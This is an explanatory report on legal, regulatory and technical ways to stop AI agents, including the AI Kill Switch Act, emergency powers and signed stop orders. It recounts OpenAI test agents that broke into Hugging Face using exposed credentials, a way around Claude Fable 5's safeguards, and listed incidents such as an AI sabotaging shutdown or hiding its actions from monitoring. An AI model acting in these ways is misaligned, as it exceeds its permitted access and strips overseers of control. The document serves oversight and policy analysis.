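In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), eBay had failed to block a program that was automatically collecting its listings. A court granted a preliminary injunction, treating the program's visits as trespass to eBay's property. Three years later, in *Intel v. Hamidi*, the California Supreme Court limited that argument, holding that this kind of trespass does not cover electronic messages that neither damage a computer nor impair its functioning. The importer's duplicate orders would probably not count as trespass under this rule, since a few extra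 orders do not slow a supplier's computer.

The third dispute began when LinkedIn blocked hiQ, which collected data from LinkedIn's site. hiQ won an injunction against the block, and an appeals court upheld it twice. After more than five years, a court enforced LinkedIn's contractual ban on automated collection, and the two companies agreed to a permanent injunction against hiQ. Perez concludes that being able to block a program does not prove a legal right to do so, and expects disputes over blocking AI agents to start from these cases. A service that wants to be sure of its right to refuse agents should therefore state that right in its terms. Hugging Face had a stronger legal position than LinkedIn because it was expelling an intruder.

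Accessing another company's machine without permission is much riskier. Suppose the supplier guessed the password to the importer's server and shut down the purchasing program. US computer-crime law covers accessing or damaging a computer without authorisation, and an executive order of June 2026 directs the attorney general to prioritise cases in which the offender used AI. A good motive might persuade a prosecutor to drop the case, but the access would still be unauthorised. The doctrines that protect uninvited helpers developed from cases about stabled horses and spoiling tomatoes, and a supplier would be unwise to rely on them for breaking into a server.

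Counter-attacks can also hit the wrong target. The relay account in the July incident belonged to neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face, and the agents had entered it with credentials left exposed online. Anyone who traced the agents to that account and attacked it could have damaged a bystander's account while the agents kept running elsewhere. Hall reports that Vermeer has explored "hunter/killer" AI agents that would track down and disrupt a rogue system. These are speculative and would need a very reliable way to tell the rogue system from the machines it had taken over.

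### Court orders against unknown owners

An outsider who needs to stop an agent on someone else's machine can ask a court for an order, even without knowing the defendant's name. In *AMP v. Persons Unknown* (2011), the English High Court barred unidentified people from distributing intimate images taken from a woman's missing phone.

American courts have used similar proceedings against *botnets*, networks of infected computers that an attacker controls remotely. Perez cites two cases. Microsoft sued 27 unnamed defendants over the Waledac botnet in 2010, and the US government obtained a temporary restraining order against 13 unnamed defendants over the Coreflood botnet in 2011.

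A botnet takedown targets the infrastructure that connects the infected computers, so investigators do not have to reach each owner. This approach suits offline agents because a computer that is switched off during the takedown will have a different source of commands, or none, when it next connects. Similarly, if a court ordered the importer's lab to refuse calls from the purchasing program, the order would take effect when the server came back online at 06:00 on Monday.

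Getting the order by then is difficult. Perez points out that a fast judge cannot shorten the time it takes to notice a threat, work out what infrastructure it depends on and apply to the court. The US Supreme Court has also held that a mere possibility of irreparable harm is not enough for a preliminary injunction. The supplier would struggle to meet that test, because money can normally compensate it for unwanted stock.

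A court's power may also end at the border. Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order requiring Google to remove search results worldwide, while the EU's top court declined to require worldwide removal in a different case. If the freight firm were abroad, an order from the importer's home court might not bind it.

Companies can cooperate without going to court, but only while everyone is willing. When the Conficker worm spread from November 2008, antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage domain names worked together to contain it. One participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

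The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law of 2025, lets people whose intimate images appear online without consent get them removed without going to court. They can send a request to the platform, which must remove the images within 48 hours. A similar law for agents might let a supplier that had received duplicate orders require a bank to hold the payments briefly. The process works for images partly because the person depicted is easy to identify and usually knows whether they consented, but a supplier cannot be as sure that a second order was a mistake.

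### Driverless cars and aircraft

Safety regulators often stop machines they do not own by suspending a permit. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021. In October 2023 it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. The company had to keep its cars off the road, so the regulator did not have to take control of any of them.

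The FAA used a broader power when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after two fatal crashes. It acted on preliminary evidence before investigators had established the cause, and two days after China grounded the plane. The order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. An order to halt agents needs a similar provision for work that would be dangerous to abandon halfway.

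A regulator can also restrict what a machine does without taking it out of use. In December 2023, the federal road-safety regulator recalled about two million Teslas over a steering feature. A software update added warnings and restrictions, and the cars stayed on the road.

These precedents do not fit the importer's case well. A regulator can suspend a driverless-car company's permit and contact its staff. An ordinary business needs no permit to run a purchasing agent, so the regulator has none to suspend, and the agent's owner may be the only person who knows how it works.

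Some emergency powers do not depend on a permit. Under the US Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can sue to stop an imminent danger. If suing would take too long, it can issue its own order, which lasts up to sixty days. A workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can only warn the employer and workers and recommend that the government go to court. A law on agents could follow either model, depending on how far legislators trust officials to act alone.

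### What AI laws provide

Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company policies, and found only seven with a binding requirement on stopping AI. Perez counted a requirement if it let a public authority order a halt, or obliged a company to carry one out or build in the ability to halt. The count covers enacted laws, several of which are not yet in force.

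| Law | Who may or must act | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The person assigned to oversee a high-risk system, using a stop button or similar control | When that person decides to intervene |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The organisation using a high-risk system, which must suspend its use | When it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed |
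| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency, through a request that the recipient must follow unless it has good cause not to | To prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI | The science minister, who may order a company to cease or correct a violation | After an investigation finds a breach |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | The provider, which must stop illegal content; regulators, who may order the service suspended | On discovering the content; if the provider refuses to correct a breach or the case is serious |
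| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | The provider, which must limit or stop the service; regulators, who may order it stopped | On discovering a major security threat; if the provider refuses to correct a breach or the case is serious |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | Developers and providers, which must fix, suspend or recall the system; state agencies, which may require suspension or recall | After a serious incident |
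| California, AI Transparency Act | The provider, which must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours; the customer, which must stop using the system | When the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated |

*The main stopping provisions in the seven instruments. The EU Act also contains powers over the sale and supply of AI systems.*

The EU AI Act helps least when an agent's owner cannot be reached. Article 26(5) places the duty to suspend an agent on the organisation using it, which is often the absent owner. The stop button in Article 14 is for the people overseeing the system, and public authorities have no power to press it.

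EU authorities have other powers, but these are slow or broad. A national authority that finds a system dangerous can require the company responsible to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. A recall can include disabling the system. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to withdraw it, which would stop the model for all its customers. The Commission can fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An injured outsider may complain to the national authority, which only has to take the complaint into account.

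Korea's older law is better suited to cases where the owner cannot be reached, because an agency can send its request to the service provider instead of the customer. But any central agency may make the request, so no single agency is clearly responsible for making it. Perez doubts the arrangement would work in an emergency. China's regulators usually have to warn a provider and give it time to correct a breach before they can suspend its service. Perez finds that both Chinese measures mainly serve to control information.

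None of these powers would help the importer much, because duplicate orders do not threaten anyone's life and a purchasing agent probably does not count as high-risk under EU law. Those who suffer losses of this size will still have to rely on contracts, self-defence and, occasionally, the courts.

The United States has no AI-specific law that lets a public authority halt a running system. California requires the developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents, and New York will do the same from January 2027. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, but neither law gives that authority power to intervene.

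### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

In June 2026, the US government used export controls, which restrict which foreigners may obtain sensitive technology, to stop two AI models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and had given a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies access to Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models.

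Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. The letter applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It did not order a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

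According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known, and found that other public models could detect them too. The company objected to withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people on that evidence, but it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

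Anthropic then trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the technique. The government let access return in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Perez considers this staged return, which was based on evidence that the company had fixed the problem, better than anything in existing AI laws. But no law required it, and the government never published the directive or stated its legal basis.

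The episode shows how quickly a government can stop agents by going to the company that runs their model. Any agent that depended on Fable 5 lost it that Friday evening, whether or not its owner was reachable. But the owners of those agents had done nothing wrong, and some must have had work in progress.

Export controls were also a poor fit for the problem. If Anthropic had been able to identify its foreign users, American customers could have kept using the model, including any who knew how to get around its safeguards. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as an escalation in the government's use of these controls. It advises companies to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality. Such checks would make a future directive of this kind less disruptive but no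 better at stopping a dangerous agent.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), U.S. House bill H.R. 9917, would give the government a dedicated power to shut down AI models. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI said its models were involved in the Hugging Face break-in. In *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from his congressional office, Lieu argues that the federal government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models.

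The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

The secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

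- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- an AI system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The response would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating data, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to comply in the meantime. If the secretary did not reply within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Disobeying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

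It is unclear whether the bill would have covered the incident its sponsors cite. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and that it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when they entered another company's systems, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion still applied.

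Even if the incident had qualified, the secretary could not have used the power while the agents were inside Hugging Face, because nobody had yet worked out which company to give the order to. Perez identifies other gaps. The secretary must wait until an incident has occurred, even if serious harm is clearly about to happen. An order has no time limit, and the bill sets no conditions for restarting the system. Orders go only to the company that operates the AI technology, so they would not bind a separate cloud host or the services an agent connects to.

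The bill was still in committee in mid-September, Hall reported, and had not become law by late November. On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu, newly chosen to chair the House Democratic caucus, wanted it passed in the lame-duck session, between the November elections and the new Congress in January. Otherwise the bill would lapse when the current Congress ended, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

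### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also studied how often people stop AI systems that are causing harm, using 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified every incident. Perez settled their disagreements using rules set in advance and excluded 187 incidents where AI was only incidental to the harm.

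Of the remaining 1,213 incidents, 972 involved no stop. If a company withdrew its system only after the harm was complete, that did not count as a stop. The other 241 ended in several ways.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a regulator or government | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
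| A platform or cloud provider cutting off service | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

A built-in switch was therefore the least common way to stop a system. But the database may understate how often stops succeed, because an automatic cut-off that prevents harm is unlikely to make the news.

Perez next asked what could have stopped the other 972 incidents. In 340, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing. Perez classified the missing element as legal or institutional in 506 of these, meaning the technical means existed but nobody had the authority to use them or to make someone else do so. In the other 126, the technology did not exist yet.

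The pattern reverses for agentic systems, which for Perez include driverless cars and patrolling robots as well as software agents. Of the 35 agentic cases in which something was missing, 30 lacked the technical means and only five lacked authority. This comparison was not part of the study's original plan, and it is weak evidence about purchasing agents, because stopping a car in time to avoid a crash is a very different problem from blocking a payment. Fifteen of the 30 cases involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents.

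People stopped agentic systems in about 32 percent of incidents, compared with 18 percent for non-agentic ones. Perez's figures also imply that nobody stopped the system in 82 agentic incidents, although somebody could have in 47 of them. Perez's rule for doubtful cases raises the second number somewhat, but it still suggests that giving people the means and the authority is not enough if nobody is paying attention or willing to act.

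The classifications are uncertain. In 80 percent of incidents, the two AI models agreed on what had stopped a system, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60 percent. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed five of them, which shows that the two models can make the same mistake.

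The figure of 506 depends heavily on one rule, which Claude cited in 331 of those cases. Perez treated harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal failure because the main thing missing was a duty to remove it. A reader who thinks the main obstacle is detecting such content would count many of these cases as technical failures. The finding that most incidents had no stop is much more robust, since almost 83 percent of the 677 incidents that both models classified identically, without any correction, had none.

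### Should governments have an emergency power?

Perez proposes a law that would let the agency overseeing an AI system order companies to interrupt an agent's activity when necessary to prevent serious, imminent harm. The orders could go to companies that supply computing power, host models or carry an agent's requests to its tools. Each order would identify the activity to stop, give reasons and set conditions for restarting. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed it was still needed, and those affected could seek prompt review.

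The main argument for such a power is that the companies able to stop an agent may have no duty to do so and good reasons not to. A cloud host that cuts off a paying customer loses money and may face a lawsuit. In Hall's article, Vermeer similarly argues that companies lack the incentive to use a kill switch even where one would be easy to build. An order would require the company to act, and would work even when the owner is unreachable because it goes to the company instead.

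Governments are also likely to intervene in a crisis whether or not they have a suitable law. In June, the US government used export controls to issue a secret directive that cut off far more people than it named. A statute could require published reasons, limits and a right of appeal. Anthropic objected to the directive but supports a statutory power with such safeguards.

The first objection is that a government may know too little to make the decision. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that people would have to decide when to use a kill switch, possibly before they have all the facts. The developer holds much of the relevant evidence and has a financial interest in keeping its system running. Perez would give outside evaluators a legal right to inspect models and challenge the developer's findings. That would help with dangers that build up over months,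 but would probably be too slow for one that emerges over a weekend.

An emergency order can also do lasting damage to people who were not at fault. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil disaster, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked what it called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government then replaced the order with another that had the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

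A third objection is that stopping an agent may require several companies to act in the right order. An agency with power over all of them would need a working channel to each and a way to confirm that each had complied. Those channels would also attract impostors, since a forged government order could halt many businesses at once. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute told Hall that it is "reductive" to treat such a complicated mix of technologies as a single switch.

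These objections are strongest against a power to shut down whole models. An order to suspend one account or deployment would affect far fewer people, and a mistake would be easier to correct. The Clean Air Act's sixty-day limit would be too long for many businesses that depend on an agent, so a limit of a few days, renewable on fresh evidence, would make more sense. Even to issue a narrow order, officials must know which company to send it to.

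The Hugging Face break-in is weaker evidence for an emergency power than the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act suggest. By the time anyone knew which company an order should go to, Hugging Face had ended the intrusion on its own and OpenAI was cooperating. An emergency power would be more useful when an agent's host is known but refuses to stop it, or hesitates for fear of being sued by an owner the host cannot reach.

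## How can a stop order from a third party be checked?

A recipient can check most of a stop order without contacting the owner, but only if the owner has prepared for this. The recipient must check who sent the order, whether the sender is allowed to stop this agent, whether the order is current and whether anyone has used it before. A digital signature shows who sent the order, provided nobody has stolen the key. The sender's authority is harder to confirm, because the owner may have withdrawn it while the agent was offline.

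### A sample stop order

Suppose the importer's owner has named a colleague as proxy, with authority to hold payments and refuse new orders on her own. The supplier reaches her at 22:00 on Friday, 6 November 2026. She calls the owner twice, leaves a message, waits 20 minutes and signs the order below at 22:30. Her *digital signature* is a code computed from the order and a private key that only she holds. Anyone with her public key can confirm that she signed the order and that nobody has changed it since.

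| Field | Sample value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Stop order, format 1 | Keeps anyone from reusing a signature made for another kind of document |
| Order number | 7c1e-40b2 | Lets the recipient recognise a repeat |
| Agent | The importer's purchasing agent | Limits the order to one agent |
| Grant | Version 7 | Makes the order useless against a later grant |
| Measures | Refuse new purchases; hold unsent payments | Tells each recipient what to do |
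| Reason | Supplier reports duplicates; owner did not answer two calls and a message | Gives a reviewer something to check |
| Signed at | 22:30 UTC, 6 November 2026 | Shows whether the colleague had authority at the time |
| Ends | When an authorised person lifts it | Keeps the stop from lapsing unnoticed |
| Signer | The colleague's key | Identifies the public key to use |
| Authority | Fingerprint of the owner's grant to her | Ties the order to one grant of power |
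| Register | Entry 418 | Shows how recent a list of keys she was using |
| Signature | Computed over every field above | Reveals any change |

*counter-sign* (Kumaresan, 2026) proposes similar records for a different purpose, to get a person's signed approval before an agent acts. The register in the sample order, which also comes from that proposal, links each person to their keys. The firm signs every entry with a master key, and each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it, so deleting an entry from the middle breaks the chain.

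The signature needs to cover both the stop order and the fingerprint of the owner's grant. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* (Bucci, Caballero and Karp) describes a system that signed permissions and requests separately. An attacker took a valid set of permissions and attached a different request to it. The remedy was a single signature covering both.

### Checking the order on Monday morning

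At 06:00 on Monday the server wakes with purchasing suspended and collects the stop order from the gateway. The owner is on a connecting flight, and the computer that holds the register is down for maintenance. The server therefore has to make five checks using what it stored before it went to sleep: the firm's master public key, the owner's public key, a copy of the register from 18:00 on Friday and a list of the stop orders it has already applied.

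1. It arranges the fields in a standard form and tests the signature with the colleague's public key. Kumaresan requires all software to produce this form identically, byte for byte, because one extra space would make a genuine signature fail.
2. It finds her key in its copy of the register and confirms that the firm's master key signed the entry.
3. It reads the owner's grant, which she attached, and confirms the owner's signature. The grant names her, this agent and both measures. An order to retire the whole grant would fail here, because that needs a second person's agreement.
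4. It compares version numbers. The agent still holds version 7, so the order applies to it.
5. It looks for the order number in its list and does not find it.

The order passes, so the server blocks new purchases, adds the number to its list and sends back a signed receipt. The bank can make the same checks on Friday night before it holds the payments.

Neither can tell whether the colleague really called the owner, so they can only keep her statement for later review. Bucci and colleagues propose that systems estimate the owner's condition from signs such as presence and responsiveness. If the owner is unresponsive, authority passes to a designated person. If the owner is only temporarily unavailable, earlier instructions stay in force and nobody takes over. A flight looks like a temporary absence, so a strict reading of this proposal would leave the colleague without authority on Friday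 night. The condition in the importer's grant is cruder, but with it she gets an answer in time.

The freight firm may never have seen the importer's register. Reece (2026) points out in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that software can fetch an unfamiliar company's public key automatically, but somebody still has to check that the key belongs to the real company. This check is needed only once, because the company can use its old key to vouch for a new one. The two firms could most easily do it when they sign their contract.

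### When the sender's authority may have ended

The colleague's order refers to entry 418 of the register, but the server's copy ends at entry 415. At least three changes are missing, and any of them could have removed her as a proxy. The copy is also 60 hours old.

Reece wants recipients to be able to decide without calling the organisation that granted the authority. A call takes time, fails if that organisation's systems are down and reveals where its agents are working. But a recipient that relies on stored records may not know that the authority has been withdrawn. Reece would set a maximum age for those records, lower for actions with serious consequences, and have the recipient fail safe once the records are too old.

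The server fails safe by refusing a payment it can't verify, but refusing a stop order it can't verify would leave a faulty agent free to buy. The agent's permission to buy depends on the same register, so records too old to prove that the colleague may stop the agent are also too old to prove that the agent may spend money. The server should therefore keep purchasing suspended until it gets a current register, whether or not the stop order is valid.

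Bucci and colleagues would make an exception for emergency and safety-critical systems, which may continue without verification if their designers have explicitly justified it.

Suppose the register comes back at 07:30 and shows that the owner removed the colleague on Friday. The server's next step should depend on when and why the owner did so.

- If the owner removed her at 23:00, she still had authority when she signed at 22:30. The stop remains in force until someone lifts it.
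- If the owner removed her at 20:00 because she was changing jobs, the order was never valid. The server should still alert another proxy before purchasing resumes, because the supplier may be right about the duplicates.
- If the owner reported her key stolen, the time on the order proves nothing, since a thief can write any time.

OpenPGP, a standard for signing and encrypting messages, makes a similar distinction. *Revocation in OpenPGP* (Gillmor and Gallagher, 2025) explains that signatures made before a key was merely retired can remain valid, but recipients must reject all signatures from a compromised key, whatever their dates. The importer's gateway log can provide better evidence than the date on the order. If the log shows that the order arrived at 22:31 on Friday, and the thief took the colleague's phone on Saturday, the order did not come from the thief.

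An attacker might also hide that the owner has withdrawn someone's authority. Gillmor and Gallagher warn that anyone able to tamper with an OpenPGP certificate can remove a revocation so that the certificate still looks valid. In Kumaresan's design, someone could cut off the latest entries, and a recipient could detect this only if it had a trustworthy record of where the chain should end. The colleague's reference to entry 418 helps, but a thief using her key would quote an older number. The server should therefore also get the latest entry number from an independent source, such as the bank.

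### Repeated orders

A copied order carries the same valid signature as the original. Suppose the importer fixes the agent and restarts it on Tuesday, and on Wednesday a competitor who has obtained Friday's order sends it again. The signature shows who made the decision, but a separate rule prevents its reuse by allowing each request to accept only one decision. An early version of Sato's escalation draft said that signatures prevent this kind of replay, which Sato later corrected.

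In the importer's case, the version number provides most of the protection. If the importer restarts the agent under version 8, an order for version 7 no longer applies. If somebody lifts the hold but leaves version 7 in place, the server finds the order number in its list and rejects the copy.

The server should add a number to that list only once it has accepted the order. Reece sets a similar rule for human approvals that are good for one action, requiring that a refusal leave the approval usable. If a system marks an approval as used before it has finished checking, an attacker can use it up by submitting it with slightly wrong details, and the person who gave it may by then be out of contact. Similarly, if the importer's server marked the colleague's order as used at 06:00 and then rejected it because the register was down, the server would reject another attempt at 07:30 as a repeat.

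Reece also requires that an approval work at most once, even if several machines share the job of checking it. This would be a mistake for stop orders, which each copy of an agent has to apply for itself. If a firm ran three copies with one shared list of used orders, the first copy to stop would mark the order as used and the other two would keep working. A resume order does need Reece's rule, because a replayed one could restart an agent that someone had stopped for good reason.

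### Revocations signed in advance

OpenPGP originally let a key's owner name another person's key as a *revocation key*, so that person could sign a revocation if the owner lost control of their own key. The current standard, *OpenPGP* (Wouters, 2024), deprecates this method and forbids software from creating new designations. The preferred method is now for the owner to sign a revocation in advance and leave it with someone trusted, who can publish it when necessary.

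Gillmor and Gallagher list several questions the older method left open. For example, if Alice lets Bob revoke her key and Bob lets Carol revoke his, it is unclear whether Alice's key is still valid after Carol revokes Bob's key and Bob then revokes Alice's. A thief who takes over Alice's key creates a worse problem, because the thief can sign new settings that leave Bob out, and some software may then ignore Bob's attempt to stop the thief.

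A revocation signed in advance carries the owner's signature, so the recipient does not need to find the trusted person's key or confirm that person's authority. Wouters notes that the owner can also limit what the trusted person can do by handing over only certain kinds of revocation. Nothing public shows whom the owner trusts, so an attacker does not know whom to target.

The importer's owner could do this before leaving for the airport, by signing one order to hold payments and another to retire version 7. On Monday the server would need to check only the owner's signature, the version and the order number, not whether the colleague was still a proxy.

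The method has drawbacks. Anyone who holds such an order, including a thief, can use it at any time. The owner cannot describe in the order a fault that has not happened yet. To cancel an unused order, the owner has to move the agent to version 8, and an offline server will not receive notice of the change until it reconnects. OpenPGP revocations are also permanent, which suits a stolen key but not an agent that may need only a weekend's pause. The importer should probably sign only the hold in advance and leave retiring the grant to people who know what has happened.

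Gillmor and Gallagher tried to repair the older method by making the designation permanent. This would stop a thief with the owner's key from removing the trusted person, but it would also stop the owner. Their draft has expired, and a newer proposal, *OpenPGP Certificate Grammar* (Gallagher and Gillmor, 2026), does not list this kind of designation among the forms a revocation can take. A permanent proxy would be awkward for the importer, since colleagues leave and fall out. A designation that nobody can withdraw but that expires at the end of the owner's trip would offer much of the same protection.

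### Outsiders' reports under a deadline

Web security has a long-standing procedure for handling reports from people with no authority to revoke a certificate, which is a signed statement of which public key belongs to a website. Browsers rely on certificates when they connect to websites. Companies called certificate authorities issue them, and the CA/Browser Forum (2026), a group of these companies and browser makers, sets the rules for revoking certificates.

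Only the certificate's holder and the organisations involved in issuing it can start a revocation, but anyone may report a problem. The certificate authority must be able to receive and answer reports at any hour. It must revoke an ordinary certificate within 24 hours if the holder asks in writing or if it obtains evidence that someone has compromised the private key. If it obtains evidence of misuse, it should revoke the certificate within 24 hours and must do so within five days. Since a rule change by the CA/Browser Forum (2018), it must give its findings to the reporter and the holder within 24 hours.

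The authority decides, using evidence the outsider supplies. A bank could handle the supplier's complaint this way, but the deadline would matter. If the supplier reported the duplicates at 22:00 on Friday, a 24-hour deadline would expire on Saturday night, before the payments leave at 09:00 on Monday. A five-day deadline would expire on Wednesday, after they had left. Duplicate orders look more like misuse than a stolen key, so the five-day deadline would probably apply, and a bank that copied these rules exactly could comply and still send the money. To prevent that, it would need to hold the payments while it investigated.

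The supplier's two identical purchase orders are also much weaker evidence than a message signed with a website's private key, which proves conclusively that the signer has the key.

Certificate authorities do not always meet their deadlines. Katerbarg (2025), in *Sectigo*, disclosed that an email queue problem, discovered on 13 October, had kept the authority Sectigo from answering several reports within 24 hours. On 10 October, Katerbarg (2025), in *Draft Ballot SC-XX*, had circulated a proposal, drafted mostly by Google's Chrome team, to encourage clearer and more useful reports from outsiders.

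Large customers can also make a deadline hard to keep. Mozilla Bugzilla's *DigiCert*, a public discussion of delayed revocations at another authority, records that several major customers had great difficulty replacing their certificates within 24 hours. One participant complained that authorities often give the same reasons for delay. The Forum now requires every authority to keep a plan for revoking certificates in bulk and to test it each year. A bank that holds an agent's payments would face similar pressure from customers with no other way to pay, so an importer should have a person ready to place urgent orders by hand.

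### Emergency access to medical implants

If a patient with an implanted defibrillator collapses abroad, a doctor who has never met them may need to reprogram the device immediately, with no time to obtain a key. But letting anyone send it commands is dangerous. In 2008, Daniel Halperin and colleagues used a software-controlled radio to attack a commercial defibrillator in a laboratory. They changed its settings and made it deliver a shock that could have caused a deadly heart rhythm in a patient.

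In the same year, Tamara Denning, Kevin Fu and Tadayoshi Kohno proposed a "cloaker" that the patient would wear. While the patient wears it, the implant accepts commands only from approved equipment. If a doctor takes it off, the implant accepts commands from anyone nearby. Masoud Rostami and colleagues suggested in 2013 that the doctor's equipment should instead prove that it is touching the patient. The equipment and the implant both measure the heartbeat, and the implant grants access if the readings match.

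These designs accept physical presence in place of credentials. An importer could do the same with a switch at the branch office that suspends purchasing. A caretaker could press it after a phone call from the supplier, but an attacker in another country could not reach it.

Another rule, modeled on the cloaker, would let an agent accept orders from more people when its owner is out of reach. This is riskier for an agent on a network, because an attacker who can block the owner's connection could decide when the looser rule applies.

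### How many signatures?

A firm worried about stolen keys can require several proxies to sign. Suppose it names five. Each is reachable with probability 0.8, and there is a 0.02 probability that someone has stolen any given proxy's key. If these events are all independent and an order needs *k* signatures, the chance of reaching enough proxies is

*A*(*k*) = Σ C(5, *i*) × 0.8^*i* × 0.2^(5−*i*), summed from *i* = *k* to 5,

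where C(5, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from five. Replacing 0.8 with 0.02 and 0.2 with 0.98 gives the chance that thieves hold enough keys to forge an order.

| Signatures required | Enough proxies reachable | Enough keys stolen to forge an order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 0.38% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 0.008% |
| 4 | 73.7% | 0.00008% |

Requiring two signatures is a good choice under these assumptions. It makes a forgery 25 times less likely than requiring one, and the firm fails to reach enough people in only about one in 150 emergencies, compared with about one in 17 if it requires three.

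The assumption of independence is doubtful. If all five proxies keep their keys in the same password manager, and there is a 1 percent chance that someone breaks into it, the risk of forgery when two signatures are required rises to about 1.4 percent. Requiring a third signature lowers it only to 1.0 percent. If there is a 5 percent chance that all five are at a company retreat with no signal, the chance of getting two signatures falls to 94.4 percent. Naming an outside accountant who keeps their key elsewhere may help more than adding another colleague from the same office.

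Kumaresan's draft supports this kind of rule. When an action needs several approvals, each must come from a different key, and the service that collects them holds none of those keys. Someone who takes over the service therefore cannot forge approvals, but can delay or withhold them. If too few arrive in time, a preset default applies. In one example, an agent asks to release a payment to a vendor, nobody answers within 600 seconds, and the payment does not go ahead.

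Rejection is a sensible default for a payment but a poor one for a stop order. If the agent could continue whenever it received no messages, an attacker could keep it running by blocking the proxies' messages. It would be safer to suspend purchasing when the first valid signature arrives and use the waiting time to look for another.

Several people can also share control of a revocation signed in advance. Wouters allows the owner to split it into pieces so that some of the holders must combine theirs before anyone can use the revocation. Gillmor and Gallagher planned to explain how to do this but left that part of their draft unfinished.

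### Should stopping need less proof than resuming?

A stop order can reasonably require weaker proof than a restart order. If someone pauses a purchasing agent by mistake, it can usually continue later, but a mistaken restart may let it send money that nobody can recover. The importer might accept one proxy's signature to stop the agent but require two signatures and a current register to restart it. This reasoning assumes that a pause does little harm, which is not true of every agent.

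The usual reply is that making stops easier to issue also makes sabotage easier. Under the one-signature rule, a thief has a 9.6 percent chance of being able to halt the agent at will. Sato acknowledges a similar risk in the escalation draft, where anyone who can trigger a request for human judgement can pause the agent's work until the request is resolved. The draft therefore limits how often an agent's session can trigger some kinds of request.

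False alarms also wear people down. In Sato's example, a manager spends 45 seconds on each approval at first but less than three seconds after the fortieth, and the system then blocks further approvals for 30 minutes. Bucci and colleagues warn that people who face too many checks may grant broad authority just to end the interruptions. A saboteur could send the importer's staff repeated false alarms until they lifted every hold without looking.

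Demanding more proof for every stop would prevent much of this, but it would also delay stops in genuine emergencies. It is better to limit what a weakly proven order can do. For example, one proxy's signature might suspend purchasing for four hours, after which the stop would lapse unless another proxy signed. With four other proxies, the chance that at least one is reachable is 99.84 percent. A thief with one key could interrupt purchasing for four hours, and the firm could bar that key from ordering another stop until somebody had reviewed the first.

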